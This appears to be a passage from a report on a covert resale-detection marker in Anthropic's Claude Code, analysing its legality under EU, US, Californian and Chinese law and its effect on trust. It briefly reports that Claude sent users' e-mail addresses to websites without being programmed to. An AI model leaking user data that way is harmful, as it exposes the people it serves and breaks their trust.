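A regulator could answer many of the questions about the Claude Code marker that outsiders cannot, because it can order a company to hand over server logs and internal documents. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known regulatory inquiry, lawsuit or court ruling over the marker. Whether it was lawful therefore depends on how general rules apply to it, and legislators mostly wrote those rules with cookies, advertising and fraud in mind.

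The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and has no legal weight. An AI system wrote its summary, and the page carries a notice that the content does not represent the OECD's official views. The explanation of why the event counts as an incident mentions a boss's use of AI projections, which evidently belongs to another story.

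### Reading settings from a computer in the EU

The rule behind cookie banners is Article 5(3) of the European Union's *Directive 2002/58/EC* (2002), usually called the ePrivacy Directive. It applies when a company stores information on someone's device or accesses information already there. The company must first explain its purposes clearly and get the subscriber's or user's consent, unless one of two exceptions applies. Each member state implements the rule through its own law.

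In a 2019 case about the lottery site Planet49, the EU's Court of Justice held that the rule protects any information on the device, whether or not it is personal data. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) explains that the moment of access is what matters. A company therefore can't escape the rule by arguing that three bits don't identify anyone.

Whether Claude Code "gained access" to anything is less settled. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, gives its view in *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023). Under the guidelines, a program may use information inside the device without triggering the rule, but the rule may apply once the information, "or any derivation of this information", is accessed over the network. The EDPB treats it as access when a company distributes software that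 works something out on the device and sends the result to a server.

The marker fits this description closely. Claude Code read the endpoint setting and the time zone, compared them with its lists, and encoded the result in the punctuation of a request. On the EDPB's reading, it doesn't matter that the user chose the setting or that the program sent only a category and not the hostname.

The EDPB says the rule may still apply when one company instructs the device to send information and another receives it, so a marked line that reached DeepSeek through a gateway would not clearly be exempt. The rule also requires a public network, and a company's own gateway may be on a private one. The EDPB discusses a similar case in which a sensor passes data to a phone over a direct connection. That step may fall outside the rule, but the rule applies once the phone is instructed to send the data to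 a remote server.

Unmarked requests are harder to classify. If the New York bank had a Frankfurt branch that used the same gateway, Claude Code would have read the branch's settings, found no match and written the ordinary date line. Anthropic could have inferred only that the request was not one it wanted to flag. A regulator could also call that a result, but a case based on it would be weak.

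The guidelines do not bind courts, and lawyers have criticised them. The passages described here come from the November 2023 draft, but Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) reports that the final October 2024 version made minimal changes. Mondaq objects that the EDPB counts even a brief presence in a computer's working memory as storage, which would bring almost anything on a screen under the rule. The lawyer Peter Craddock points out that German regulators took a narrower view in 2021. They took access to mean a targeted transmission that the user had not initiated, and excluded information that a browser inevitably sends.

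Even the narrower view probably covers the marker. A programmer initiates the request to Claude but not the change to the apostrophe, and sending a request does not make that change inevitable. The argument also does not depend on the dispute about working memory, because the time zone is an ordinary stored setting. No court has applied either view to text in a prompt.

### The "strictly necessary" exception

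One exception to the consent rule covers access for the sole purpose of transmitting a communication. Claude Code has to read the endpoint setting to know where to send a request, so that step is exempt. It then compared the hostname in that setting with a list of suspected resellers, which is a different purpose.

The other exception covers access that is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested. The EDPB's guidelines do not cover the exceptions, so the main guidance is still a 2012 opinion by its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party. Under that opinion, according to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2012), access must be necessary from the user's point of view, not the provider's. According to the summary in W3C's *Art 29 WP Opinion*, the exempt uses include "user centric security cookies", which detect attempts to abuse a login.

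In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party applied the consent rule to device fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its combination of settings. Out-Law News reports that the Working Party said a service may use a fingerprint without consent to stop a criminal from repeatedly trying to log in to an account previously used on that device, but needs consent to use one as part of checking users' identities before letting them in.

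The exempt security uses protect the user from an intruder, so the marker, which protected Anthropic from some of its users, fits poorly. Anthropic could reply that users ask for a service on its terms, which forbid resale, and that it can't offer such a service without some way to enforce them. But it is difficult to call the marker strictly necessary, because it did nothing for direct connections and Claude Code worked both before Anthropic added it and after Anthropic withdrew it. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reported the withdrawal on 1 July.

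Thereallo asked only for openness, but if the exception doesn't apply, EU law required Anthropic to get consent, so the 100-word notice drafted earlier would not have been enough. The directive refers to the "subscriber or user", so an employer that holds the subscription might be able to consent on its staff's behalf. But consent must also be given freely, and a regulator might doubt that it was if the only alternative was to stop using the gateway.

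The European Commission has proposed changing this rule in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, device access that involves an individual's personal data would move to a new Article 88a of the EU's general data protection law, while Article 5(3) would still govern other device access. The same altered apostrophe could then fall under one law if it came from a freelancer and another if it came from a company. EDRi objects that the split undermines legal certainty.

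The Commission's draft of Article 88a also has an exception for keeping a requested service secure, which a provider might try to extend to detecting resale. In June 2026, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that this part of the package was still before the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. Later that month, PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* (2026) reported that the Council's latest text kept Article 88a. Anthropic used the marker while the existing rule was in force.

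### When the signal is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to information about an identifiable person. The marker alone could not identify anyone, but it arrived in a request tied to an account. If the account belonged to an individual freelance programmer, Anthropic could tell from a line with slashes that a known customer's computer was set to mainland Chinese time, and that information is personal data.

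If the account belonged to a reseller with hundreds of customers, Anthropic might have been unable to tell whom the date line described. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute between the EU's data protection supervisor and its bank resolution authority, that coded data can be personal for an organisation that can link it to someone and not for one that cannot. The same date line could therefore be personal data in one request and not in another. SCL's *Article 29 Working Party* notes that the 2014 opinion treated device fingerprints as potentially personal data, but a fingerprint distinguishes devices far more finely than the marker did.

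Where the GDPR applies, a company needs a legal basis for using the data. The most likely basis here is legitimate interests, which has three tests according to Mondaq's *Developments in data protection law* (2024). The company's interest must be lawful, specific and real. The processing must be necessary, meaning no less invasive alternative exists. The interest must also outweigh the rights and interests of the people concerned.

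Anthropic would probably pass the first test, since the GDPR's preamble recognises preventing fraud as a legitimate interest. The necessity test is less clear-cut. A named telemetry field would have been open but easier for relays to remove, and analysing accounts would have been more intrusive. In the balancing test, secrecy counts against Anthropic because, under the preamble, companies should consider what people reasonably expect. The breadth of the list, which included every address ending in .cn, also counts against it.

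Even if Anthropic passed all three tests, its legitimate interests could not replace the consent that Article 5(3) requires for reading the device. Those interests could at most justify what Anthropic's servers did with the signal afterwards.

The GDPR also requires companies to tell people, in clear and accessible language, what they do with personal data (Article 12). They must explain, among other things, their purposes, their legal basis, who receives the data and how long they keep it. Article 13 sets out these requirements for data that a company collects from the person, and Article 14 does so for data from elsewhere.

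Article 14 lets a company withhold the information if providing it would seriously impair the aim of the processing, although the company must still protect people's interests, for example by publishing a general notice. Article 13 has no such exception. In December 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 13 applies to footage from body cameras worn by ticket inspectors in Stockholm, even though passengers do not actively hand over data. A setting that a program reads from the user's own computer seems similar. If so, Anthropic could not have justified its silence by arguing that a notice would tip off resellers. Member states can restrict the duty to inform by law, but a company can't exempt itself.

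Article 13 doesn't require a company to explain what each type of apostrophe means. The GDPR comes closer when a company makes a significant decision about someone entirely by machine, such as closing an account because of a mark. That person can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. In a 2025 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles the company actually applied, but need not include the algorithm. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This resembles the confidential audit discussed earlier, except that the company can't choose the auditor.

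### A complaint in Malta

A dispute over another Anthropic program shows how hard it can be to find a regulator. Alexander Hanff, a privacy specialist who publishes as That Privacy Guy (2026), complained to Malta's data protection commissioner on 27 April 2026 about the Claude Desktop app. He had found that it wrote small configuration files into the folders of seven web browsers on his computer, so that browser extensions he had not installed could communicate with a helper program. He counted 18 occasions between 9 March and 27 April. Before complaining, he sent Anthropic a formal notice arguing that this broke Article 5(3) and Malta's criminal code.

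The files were unrelated to the marker, and the complaint was about storing information, not reading it. But Article 5(3) covers both storing and reading, so a complaint about the marker could face the same obstacles.

The commissioner replied on 5 May. Anthropic's privacy policy names Anthropic Ireland Limited as responsible for the personal data of people in the European Economic Area. Under the GDPR, one national regulator leads a company's cross-border cases, so the commissioner transferred the complaint to Ireland. The ePrivacy Directive has no such arrangement, and the commissioner said its powers under Malta's version were limited to entities established in Malta. On 8 May it advised Hanff to take the ePrivacy part of his complaint to the Irish regulator himself.

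Hanff argues that this leaves people in Malta without protection, because the Irish regulator refused his earlier ePrivacy complaint on the ground that he did not live in Ireland. That refusal came years ago in another case, so it doesn't establish what Ireland would do now. His criticism of Malta is stronger. The commissioner relied on an internal EDPB document that lets a regulator act against a company with no local establishment if national law provides another criterion, and concluded that Maltese law provides none. Hanff planned to ask the European Commission to act against Malta. Neither regulator is known to have ruled on whether Anthropic broke the law.

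The Berlin university group would be in a better position. Germany's law on device access covers companies that provide services in Germany, even if they have no office there. The group could complain to a German regulator about the reading of its settings, while any complaint about personal data would probably go to Ireland. France's data protection authority used such powers in December 2020 to fine Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million for placing advertising cookies without consent, and did not have to wait for Ireland or Luxembourg to take the lead.

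### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name is a "provider". A "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The term does not refer to the company that writes a model's system prompt. For Claude Code, Anthropic is therefore the provider, and the Berlin group whose requests it marked is the deployer.

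Article 50(2) requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text. United Nations University points out that the duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, and that the accompanying code of practice exempts texts under 200 tokens. Anthropic published its notice about output watermarks to meet this duty. The duty does not cover the date line, because ordinary program code writes that line for the model to read. Article 50(2) therefore did not require Anthropic to disclose the marker, and Anthropic could not defend the marker as compliance.

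No other provision of the Act deals specifically with hidden signals in a model's input. Makers of high-risk systems must give deployers instructions that explain how the system works, but a general coding assistant is not normally high-risk. Makers of general-purpose models must give technical information to companies that build products on them, but the required list does not mention signals that a client program adds. The Act also bans subliminal and deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The marker was meant to send information to Anthropic's servers, and there is no evidence that it changed what users did.

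### Section 5 of the FTC Act, and the Sears case

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies largely on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so users cannot sue under it.

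The closest precedent is the FTC's 2009 complaint against the retailer Sears. According to the complaint, Sears offered customers $10 to install software that it said would track their "online browsing". The software recorded nearly everything they did on the internet, including the contents of shopping carts, online bank statements and prescription records. Sears described this starting at about the 75th line of a licence agreement, which customers saw in a box showing ten lines at a time. The FTC called this deceptive because Sears had not adequately disclosed how much the software collected.

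Sears settled without admitting that it had broken the law. The FTC's order required Sears to destroy the data it had collected. For any future tracking software, Sears had to use a screen separate from the licence agreement to show customers what the software would record, and get their express consent before installation.

The case shows that the FTC may treat a disclosure as inadequate if people are unlikely to read it. But the order binds only Sears, and the marker revealed far less than bank statements do. In 2018, at Sears's request, the FTC also narrowed the order to exclude software that tracks only its own configuration, how well it works or how people use it. Claude Code's endpoint setting is arguably part of its own configuration, but because the computer's time zone is not, even the narrower order might have covered a program that reported the time zone.

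A deception case against Anthropic would probably rest on omission, since its description of Claude Code's telemetry did not mention the marker. Schmalbach contrasts the marker with normal telemetry, which has a name, a defined format and a policy covering it. The FTC would have to show that the omission misled reasonable customers and mattered to them. Both are plausible for a company that had turned telemetry off and ran its own gateway, but less so for a hobbyist. An unfairness case would be harder, because nobody has published an example of Anthropic blocking an account because of the marker.

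### Verizon's hidden header

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and network companies, has dealt with a hidden signal technically more like the marker. In December 2012, Verizon Wireless began adding a header with a unique identifier to its customers' mobile web traffic so that advertisers could target them. Customers could not see the header, and Verizon did not disclose it until October 2014. One advertising partner used the identifier to restore tracking cookies that customers had deleted.

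In a March 2016 settlement, Verizon paid $1.35 million and agreed to tell customers about the header. It also agreed to get their explicit consent before sharing the header with other companies for advertising. For sharing within the Verizon group, it could instead let customers opt out.

Verizon and Anthropic both added a signal to a customer's traffic without saying so, and others along the route could read it. Schmalbach notes that a router that receives the prompt can see Anthropic's marker. However, Verizon's header identified each customer to websites, while Anthropic's marker sorted requests into eight groups. The FCC also relied on duties that apply to communications carriers, and Anthropic is not a carrier. The settlement shows how one American regulator dealt with a hidden signal, but it creates no rule for AI companies.

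### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act requires large companies to tell people, at or before collection, what categories of personal information they collect, why, and how long they keep them. Personal information includes anything a company could reasonably link, even indirectly, to a particular person or household, so a mark attached to a single user's account would probably qualify. The act gives companies some freedom to use data for security, but they must still give notice. As under the GDPR, a company can describe a category such as "network settings" without revealing how it encodes them.

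California's spyware law is a poor fit, even though critics called the marker spyware. Its data collection rules cover information that software takes by intentionally deceptive means, such as keystrokes, a record of nearly all the websites someone visits, or financial account numbers, none of which the marker collected.

A private plaintiff might instead sue under the state's ban on pen registers. These were originally devices that recorded the numbers dialled from a telephone, but the law also covers a "process" that records addressing or routing information. Since 2023 many people have sued website owners under it for collecting internet addresses, and courts have disagreed about whether it applies. A plaintiff could argue that a category derived from a gateway's hostname is routing information. Anthropic could answer that it recorded no address, and might also invoke an exception for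 communication service providers protecting their property or preventing abuse. The law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, which might attract lawyers even if the argument is weak.

Anthropic faces a consumer case in California over how much use it advertised for its more expensive subscriptions. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a federal magistrate judge narrowed the case but let it continue because the advertising was "plausibly misleading". The case shows that customers can get a court to examine what Anthropic tells them about its products, though it does not concern the marker.

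California also has a law on marking AI output, which covers images, video and audio but not text. Like Article 50(2), it does not cover inputs.

### Consent in China

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, allows a company to process personal information only with consent or on another basis from a fixed list, such as when the processing is necessary for a contract with the person. The list has no general basis for a company's legitimate interests, so Anthropic would have less room for argument than in the EU. Consent must be voluntary, explicit and informed. A company must tell people who it is, what information it handles, why and how it handles it, and how long it keeps the information. If it relies on consent, it needs separate consent to send the information abroad.

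The law applies to foreign companies that serve people in China and to those that analyse or assess the behaviour of people there. A program that checks whether a computer is set to mainland Chinese time in order to detect resale could fall under the second description. Anthropic could object that it does not offer its products in China and that nobody there had permission to use them, but that would then not settle whether the law applies.

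The signal would still have to relate to an identifiable person, which is doubtful for customers hidden behind a reseller. China's industry ministry objected to the lack of consent when it warned about the marker in July, but it issued the warning through a vulnerability database. The Cyberspace Administration, which coordinates enforcement of the law, has announced no decision about the marker.

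### What terms and privacy policies can authorise

A provider's terms can forbid resale and distillation, and allow it to close the accounts of people who break the rules. These terms support the provider's right to investigate, but don't authorise every method. In the EU, a clause in a long contract can't replace a user's consent to having information read from their device. In the Planet49 case, the Court of Justice ruled that a box the company had ticked in advance was not valid consent. Chinese law generally forbids a company to refuse service because someone won't consent to the use of their personal information, unless the company needs that information to provide the service.

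A company's terms have more force in the United States, as long as the company does not hide an important fact in them. The FTC has warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to permit new uses of data may be unfair or deceptive.

Anthropic could point to the privacy policy in force in 2025, which listed a device's time zone setting among the technical information the company receives, and preventing fraud and abuse among its purposes. This weakens any claim that users had no notice. But a reader would probably have taken this to mean ordinary connection data, and would not have learned that Claude Code compared a gateway's hostname with a secret list.

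Business customers are in a different position because Anthropic generally handles their data under a contract and on their instructions. Under the GDPR, a company that goes outside those instructions and uses personal data for its own purposes becomes responsible for that use and must itself inform people about it. A reseller's customers may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms for the account their requests come through.

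None of the rules below requires a company to publish a marker's encoding, and no authority has applied any of them to the Claude Code marker.

| Rule | What a company must disclose | Is notice enough? | Does it reach the marker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ePrivacy Directive, Article 5(3) | What it reads from the device, and why | No; it needs consent unless an exception applies | Probably |
| GDPR, Articles 12 to 14 | Its identity, purposes, legal basis, recipients, retention period and users' rights | No; it also needs a legal basis | Yes, where Anthropic could link a mark to a person |
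| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | A machine-readable mark showing that content is AI-generated | Not applicable to inputs | No |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Facts whose omission would mislead reasonable customers on a point that matters to them | Often, if it is prominent | Arguably, as a deceptive omission |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Categories of information, purposes, retention period, and any sale or sharing | Largely, for a use like this one | Probably, where Anthropic could link a mark to a person or household |
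| California's pen register law | Enough for users to give valid consent | No; it needs consent, a court order or an exception | Uncertain |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law | Its identity, purposes and methods, the types of information, retention period and users' rights, and details of any transfer abroad | No; it needs consent or another listed basis | Possibly, where someone could identify the user |

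## What discovery does to trust

By 10 July 2026, ten days after Thereallo's article appeared, Alibaba had banned Claude Code from its offices and a Chinese government body had told the country's programmers to remove the affected versions. Both had other reasons to act against an American product, so their actions are weak evidence of lost trust. Developers elsewhere disagreed about how serious the marker was, and Anthropic's sales kept growing.

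### What Alibaba and Beijing did

Alibaba acted first, in an internal notice on 2 July. Citing "back-door risks", it put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software and banned staff from using it in the office from 10 July. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) quotes the notice. Alibaba owns the newspaper that published the article, the South China Morning Post, but an insider also confirmed the ban to the Chinese business magazine Caixin.

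Accounts of the ban's scope differ. Shen mentions only Claude Code, while Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026) describes a ban on Anthropic's AI tools. Hsiao's *Alibaba reportedly bans Claude Code for employees* (2026) adds that Alibaba told staff to remove Claude models from company computers. The models run on remote servers, so the instruction probably referred to the programs and settings that connect to them.

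Alibaba banned something that already broke Anthropic's terms. Belanger cites an anonymous source who told Reuters that Alibaba, unlike an individual user, could face legal and compliance risks if caught. The marker showed that Anthropic was looking for users who broke those terms. If Anthropic had announced the marker, Alibaba would have had the same reason to stop.

A week before the discovery, Reuters had reported Anthropic's accusation that Alibaba was behind the largest distillation campaign against Claude. Alibaba also had its own coding platform, Qoder, to promote, and told staff to use it, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Alibaba Cloud's *2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™ for Enterprise AI Coding Agents*, a promotional page, reports that over 100,000 Alibaba employees use Qoder products in their daily work. For many of them, the ban may have meant giving up a second tool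 rather than learning a new one.

The ban was still a change of direction for Alibaba, which had earlier encouraged staff to use foreign AI tools, according to Yicai's *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code*. The article also reports that Chinese users had been complaining of suspended Claude accounts since late June, so access was already becoming less reliable. CNMO's *工信部发布风险提示* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, had given its staff business accounts for Claude through a company in Singapore. Large Chinese companies evidently valued Claude enough to work around Anthropic's restrictions.

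China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry oversees, issued its warning on 8 July. According to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026), the database called the threat severe and told organisations to check their systems immediately. The Express Tribune's *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) adds that the database urged them to restrict their programming tools' outside connections. The warning was advisory and covered only versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 of Claude Code.

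Beijing's advice suggests at least some real concern about security, because it let organisations upgrade. If Beijing had wanted only to drive out an American product, it could have told them to stop using every version. But Anthropic had removed the marker a week earlier, and the warning exaggerated what the marker revealed about people's identities.

Chang (2026) reported in *Beyond Claude Code* that analysts expected the warning to speed up a move to Chinese coding tools. Cai Peng, a cybersecurity lawyer in Beijing, told Chang that more Chinese companies would abandon foreign AI tools because of security worries and the "strategic imperative" of technological self-reliance. Even if these forecasts came true, it would be hard to tell how much of the move was due to the marker.

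### What developers said

Developers outside China had less to gain from criticising Anthropic. But most of the evidence about them comes from their online posts in the first few days, and people who comment on such a story may not be typical.

Some users said they would leave. One programmer who used Claude Code for personal projects expected to switch to an open-source alternative. Others preferred OpenAI's Codex, because a marker would be harder to hide in its published code. Nobody has counted how many left, and some who said they would may have stayed.

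Others thought the marker was harmless. One called it low-resolution and "functionally anonymous", and another thought it was a good way to find people who break the rules without disturbing anyone else. A subscriber asked why honest customers should care, and suggested they might benefit if stopping resellers helped Anthropic keep its subscriptions cheap for longer.

Some commenters found the use of punctuation clever but the code around it clumsy, because Anthropic had left its lists in a program that people were bound to take apart. One compared the marker to a plastic owl in a garden, which scares off most birds and can stay up after the gardener buys something better. Another suggested that Anthropic had never expected the secret to last and only wanted a brief look at where resale was happening.

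The discovery may also have helped the resellers that Anthropic's list was meant to catch, by publicizing them. One commenter who had recently heard of such services planned to search the decoded list for an acceptable one.

Defenders of the marker mostly focused on how little information it carried. Many critics agreed that it did little harm but wondered what else the program was collecting. Both views can be right, since a harmless signal can still be a reason to look harder at the company that hid it.

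Malwarebytes thought a decision like this by a software maker could make a trusted tool unacceptable to some organisations, and advised companies not to depend on a single AI assistant. It named only Alibaba as having banned Claude Code. No large company without a stake in the distillation dispute is publicly known to have banned it.

### Sales after the discovery

Thereallo's article appeared on the last day of the second quarter, so Anthropic's quarterly results conveniently separate the periods before and after it:

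| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | – |
| Second | More than $11.5 billion | More than 140% |
| Third | $17 billion | A little under 50% |

The first two figures come from investor documents described by Fortune (2026), and the third comes from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026).

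Customers clearly did not leave in large numbers. Growth slowed, but no company can keep more than doubling its revenue every quarter, and Anthropic still added about $5.5 billion. The quarters are also hard to compare because, according to Malwarebytes, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to some of Anthropic's models on 12 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. This would have reduced sales late in the second quarter and helped them recover in the third.

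The figures are too coarse to rule out a small loss. If customers who accounted for 1 per cent of revenue had left because of the marker, Anthropic would have lost about $170 million in third-quarter revenue, or 3 per cent of the increase in its revenue. Nobody outside the company would have noticed a loss of that size. These totals would also provide little information about unauthorised users in China.

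Sales are also a poor measure of trust, because people keep using products they distrust. In 2018 Facebook users learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of them through a personality quiz. In surveys of about 3,000 users by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, the share who thought Facebook was committed to protecting their privacy fell from 79 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in April 2018. Yet in the second quarter of 2018 Facebook had 11 per cent more daily users and 42 per cent more revenue than a year earlier. There appears to be no similar survey of Claude Code users, so a fall in trust could have gone unrecorded.

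### How concealment spreads distrust

People might have disliked the marker even if Anthropic had announced it. To find out what the concealment added, researchers would have to compare people who were told about a practice with people who discovered it. *Unraveling the Personalization Paradox* (Aguirre, Mahr and colleagues, 2015) came close, using advertisements based on people's social media data. In three experiments, a more personal advertisement made people more willing to click if the company had collected the data openly, but not if it had done so covertly. Covert collection made people feel vulnerable, though signs that the company was trustworthy could partly offset this.

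Disclosure can also put customers off. In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (2019), Kim, Barasz and John told some people that an advertisement was based on what they had done on the same website, and others that it was based on their activity elsewhere. The second group was 24 per cent less interested in buying. Anthropic might therefore have annoyed some customers by telling them that it was checking their gateways and time zones. Part of the anger in July 2026 was probably about the check itself, and disclosure would not have prevented that anger.

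Deception can also damage trust for longer than selfishness alone. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and Lies*, had people play a money game over several rounds. In each round, a player could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. If passed, the money grew to $18, and the partner chose whether to return half. Players whose partner had been selfish trusted them again after a run of fair rounds. If the partner had also deceived them, their trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and the same run of fair rounds.

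Anthropic never promised that Claude Code contained no hidden signals, so the experiment applies only partly to the marker. It still somewhat supports Thereallo's complaint that Anthropic's other privacy claims had become harder to believe. Belanger notes that Anthropic had refused to let the US government use Claude for surveillance of Americans, and had gone to court over the dispute. People who admired that stand had more reason to be disappointed than customers of a company that had never taken one.

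After people learn of one hidden signal, they may also see others that don't exist. One commenter was willing to bet that Anthropic was already giving worse answers to marked requests, or at least considering it. There is no evidence of this, although Anthropic's brief use of invisible limits on Claude Fable 5 made the suspicion less far-fetched. In November, Anthropic explained that Claude had sent users' e-mail addresses to websites without being programmed to. Some people probably found that explanation harder to accept than they would have in May.

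Such suspicions can be widespread and durable even when testing doesn't support them. Consumer Reports surveyed 1,006 American adults in 2019, and 43 per cent of those with smartphones believed that their phone recorded their conversations without permission. A year earlier, *Panoptispy*, by Pan, Ren and colleagues, had examined more than 17,000 Android apps and found none that secretly recorded sound, though one sent video of the user's screen to another company. People knew that apps tracked them in ways they could not see, so they could easily take an advertisement that matched a recent conversation as proof of eavesdropping. The survey does not establish that past secrecy caused the belief.

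Distrust can also make users less secure. Anthropic delivered the marker in an ordinary update, and Malwarebytes then advised worried developers not to install updates automatically without at least a quick review. That is reasonable advice, but developers who follow it will also wait longer for security fixes. *Betrayed by Updates* (Vaniea, Rader and Wash, 2014) found a similar problem in interviews with 37 Windows users. People who had disliked an earlier update, for example because it changed a familiar program, sometimes avoided later ones, including those that would have protected them. The study concerned unwelcome surprises, not hidden tracking, and was too small to estimate how common the reaction is.

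### Printer dots and Sony BMG's rootkit

Two older hidden measures became widely known within two weeks of each other in October 2005. One had almost no commercial consequences, and the other led to a recall and several lawsuits.

The first was a pattern of tiny yellow dots that many colour laser printers add to every page. Manufacturers introduced the dots to help governments trace counterfeit money. A Xerox researcher described the practice to PC World magazine in 2004, about two decades after the company developed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, then asked people to send in test pages and worked out the code of one Xerox series. The dots form a 15-by-8 grid that encodes the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

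The dots encode a printer's serial number, which identifies one machine, so they reveal far more than the three bits in Claude Code, and they appear on everyone's pages. Even so, no manufacturer is known to have recalled a printer over them, and the practice continued. In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a scan of a leaked US National Security Agency document, and readers used the dots to determine when it was printed and on which machine. Investigators had found the source, Reality Winner, by other means. They knew that six people had printed the document and that she had e-mailed the site.

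Customers may have minded the dots but bought the printers anyway, because so many manufacturers used them that there were few alternatives. A programmer who objects to the marker can replace Claude Code with a competing product. Disclosure also makes the dots less easy to defeat than the marker, because the printer adds them automatically and most people have no easy way to stop it. Researchers in Dresden released software in 2018 that hides the code by printing extra dots over it, but counterfeiters have to know about the software and use it every time.

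The second case began when Mark Russinovich, a security expert, was testing a program that detects rootkits, which are tools that hide software from a computer's owner. It found one on his own machine. He traced it to a music CD from Sony BMG and published his findings on 31 October 2005. The CD had installed copy protection called XCP, which hid every file whose name began with a certain string of characters. The licence agreement did not mention this. About four weeks before Russinovich published, the security company F-Secure had privately warned Sony BMG.

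Within two weeks, criminals were giving their own malicious programs names that XCP would hide. Sony BMG's first tool for removing the software opened another security hole. A senior executive made matters worse by telling a radio interviewer that most people didn't know what a rootkit was, so why should they care. By mid-November the company was recalling the CDs, which covered 52 titles and had sold more than two million copies.

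Sony BMG paid US states about $5.75 million in settlements. Under a separate agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, it had to pay customers up to $150 each for damage to their computers. Customers who joined a class action received replacement discs and a choice of cash or free downloads. Over the next two years the record companies largely gave up copy protection on CDs, though they had other reasons, including its failure to stop copying.

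XCP and the marker were both meant to stop copying. Each company hid its measure from paying customers, and an outsider found it by examining their own computer. But XCP left computers open to attack and was difficult to remove, while the marker created no such security risk and users could remove it by updating Claude Code. Most of Sony BMG's costs came from recalling discs, repairing damage and settling claims about what the software did. Anthropic had no comparable damage to repair, so its lack of similar costs does not show that users forgave the concealment.
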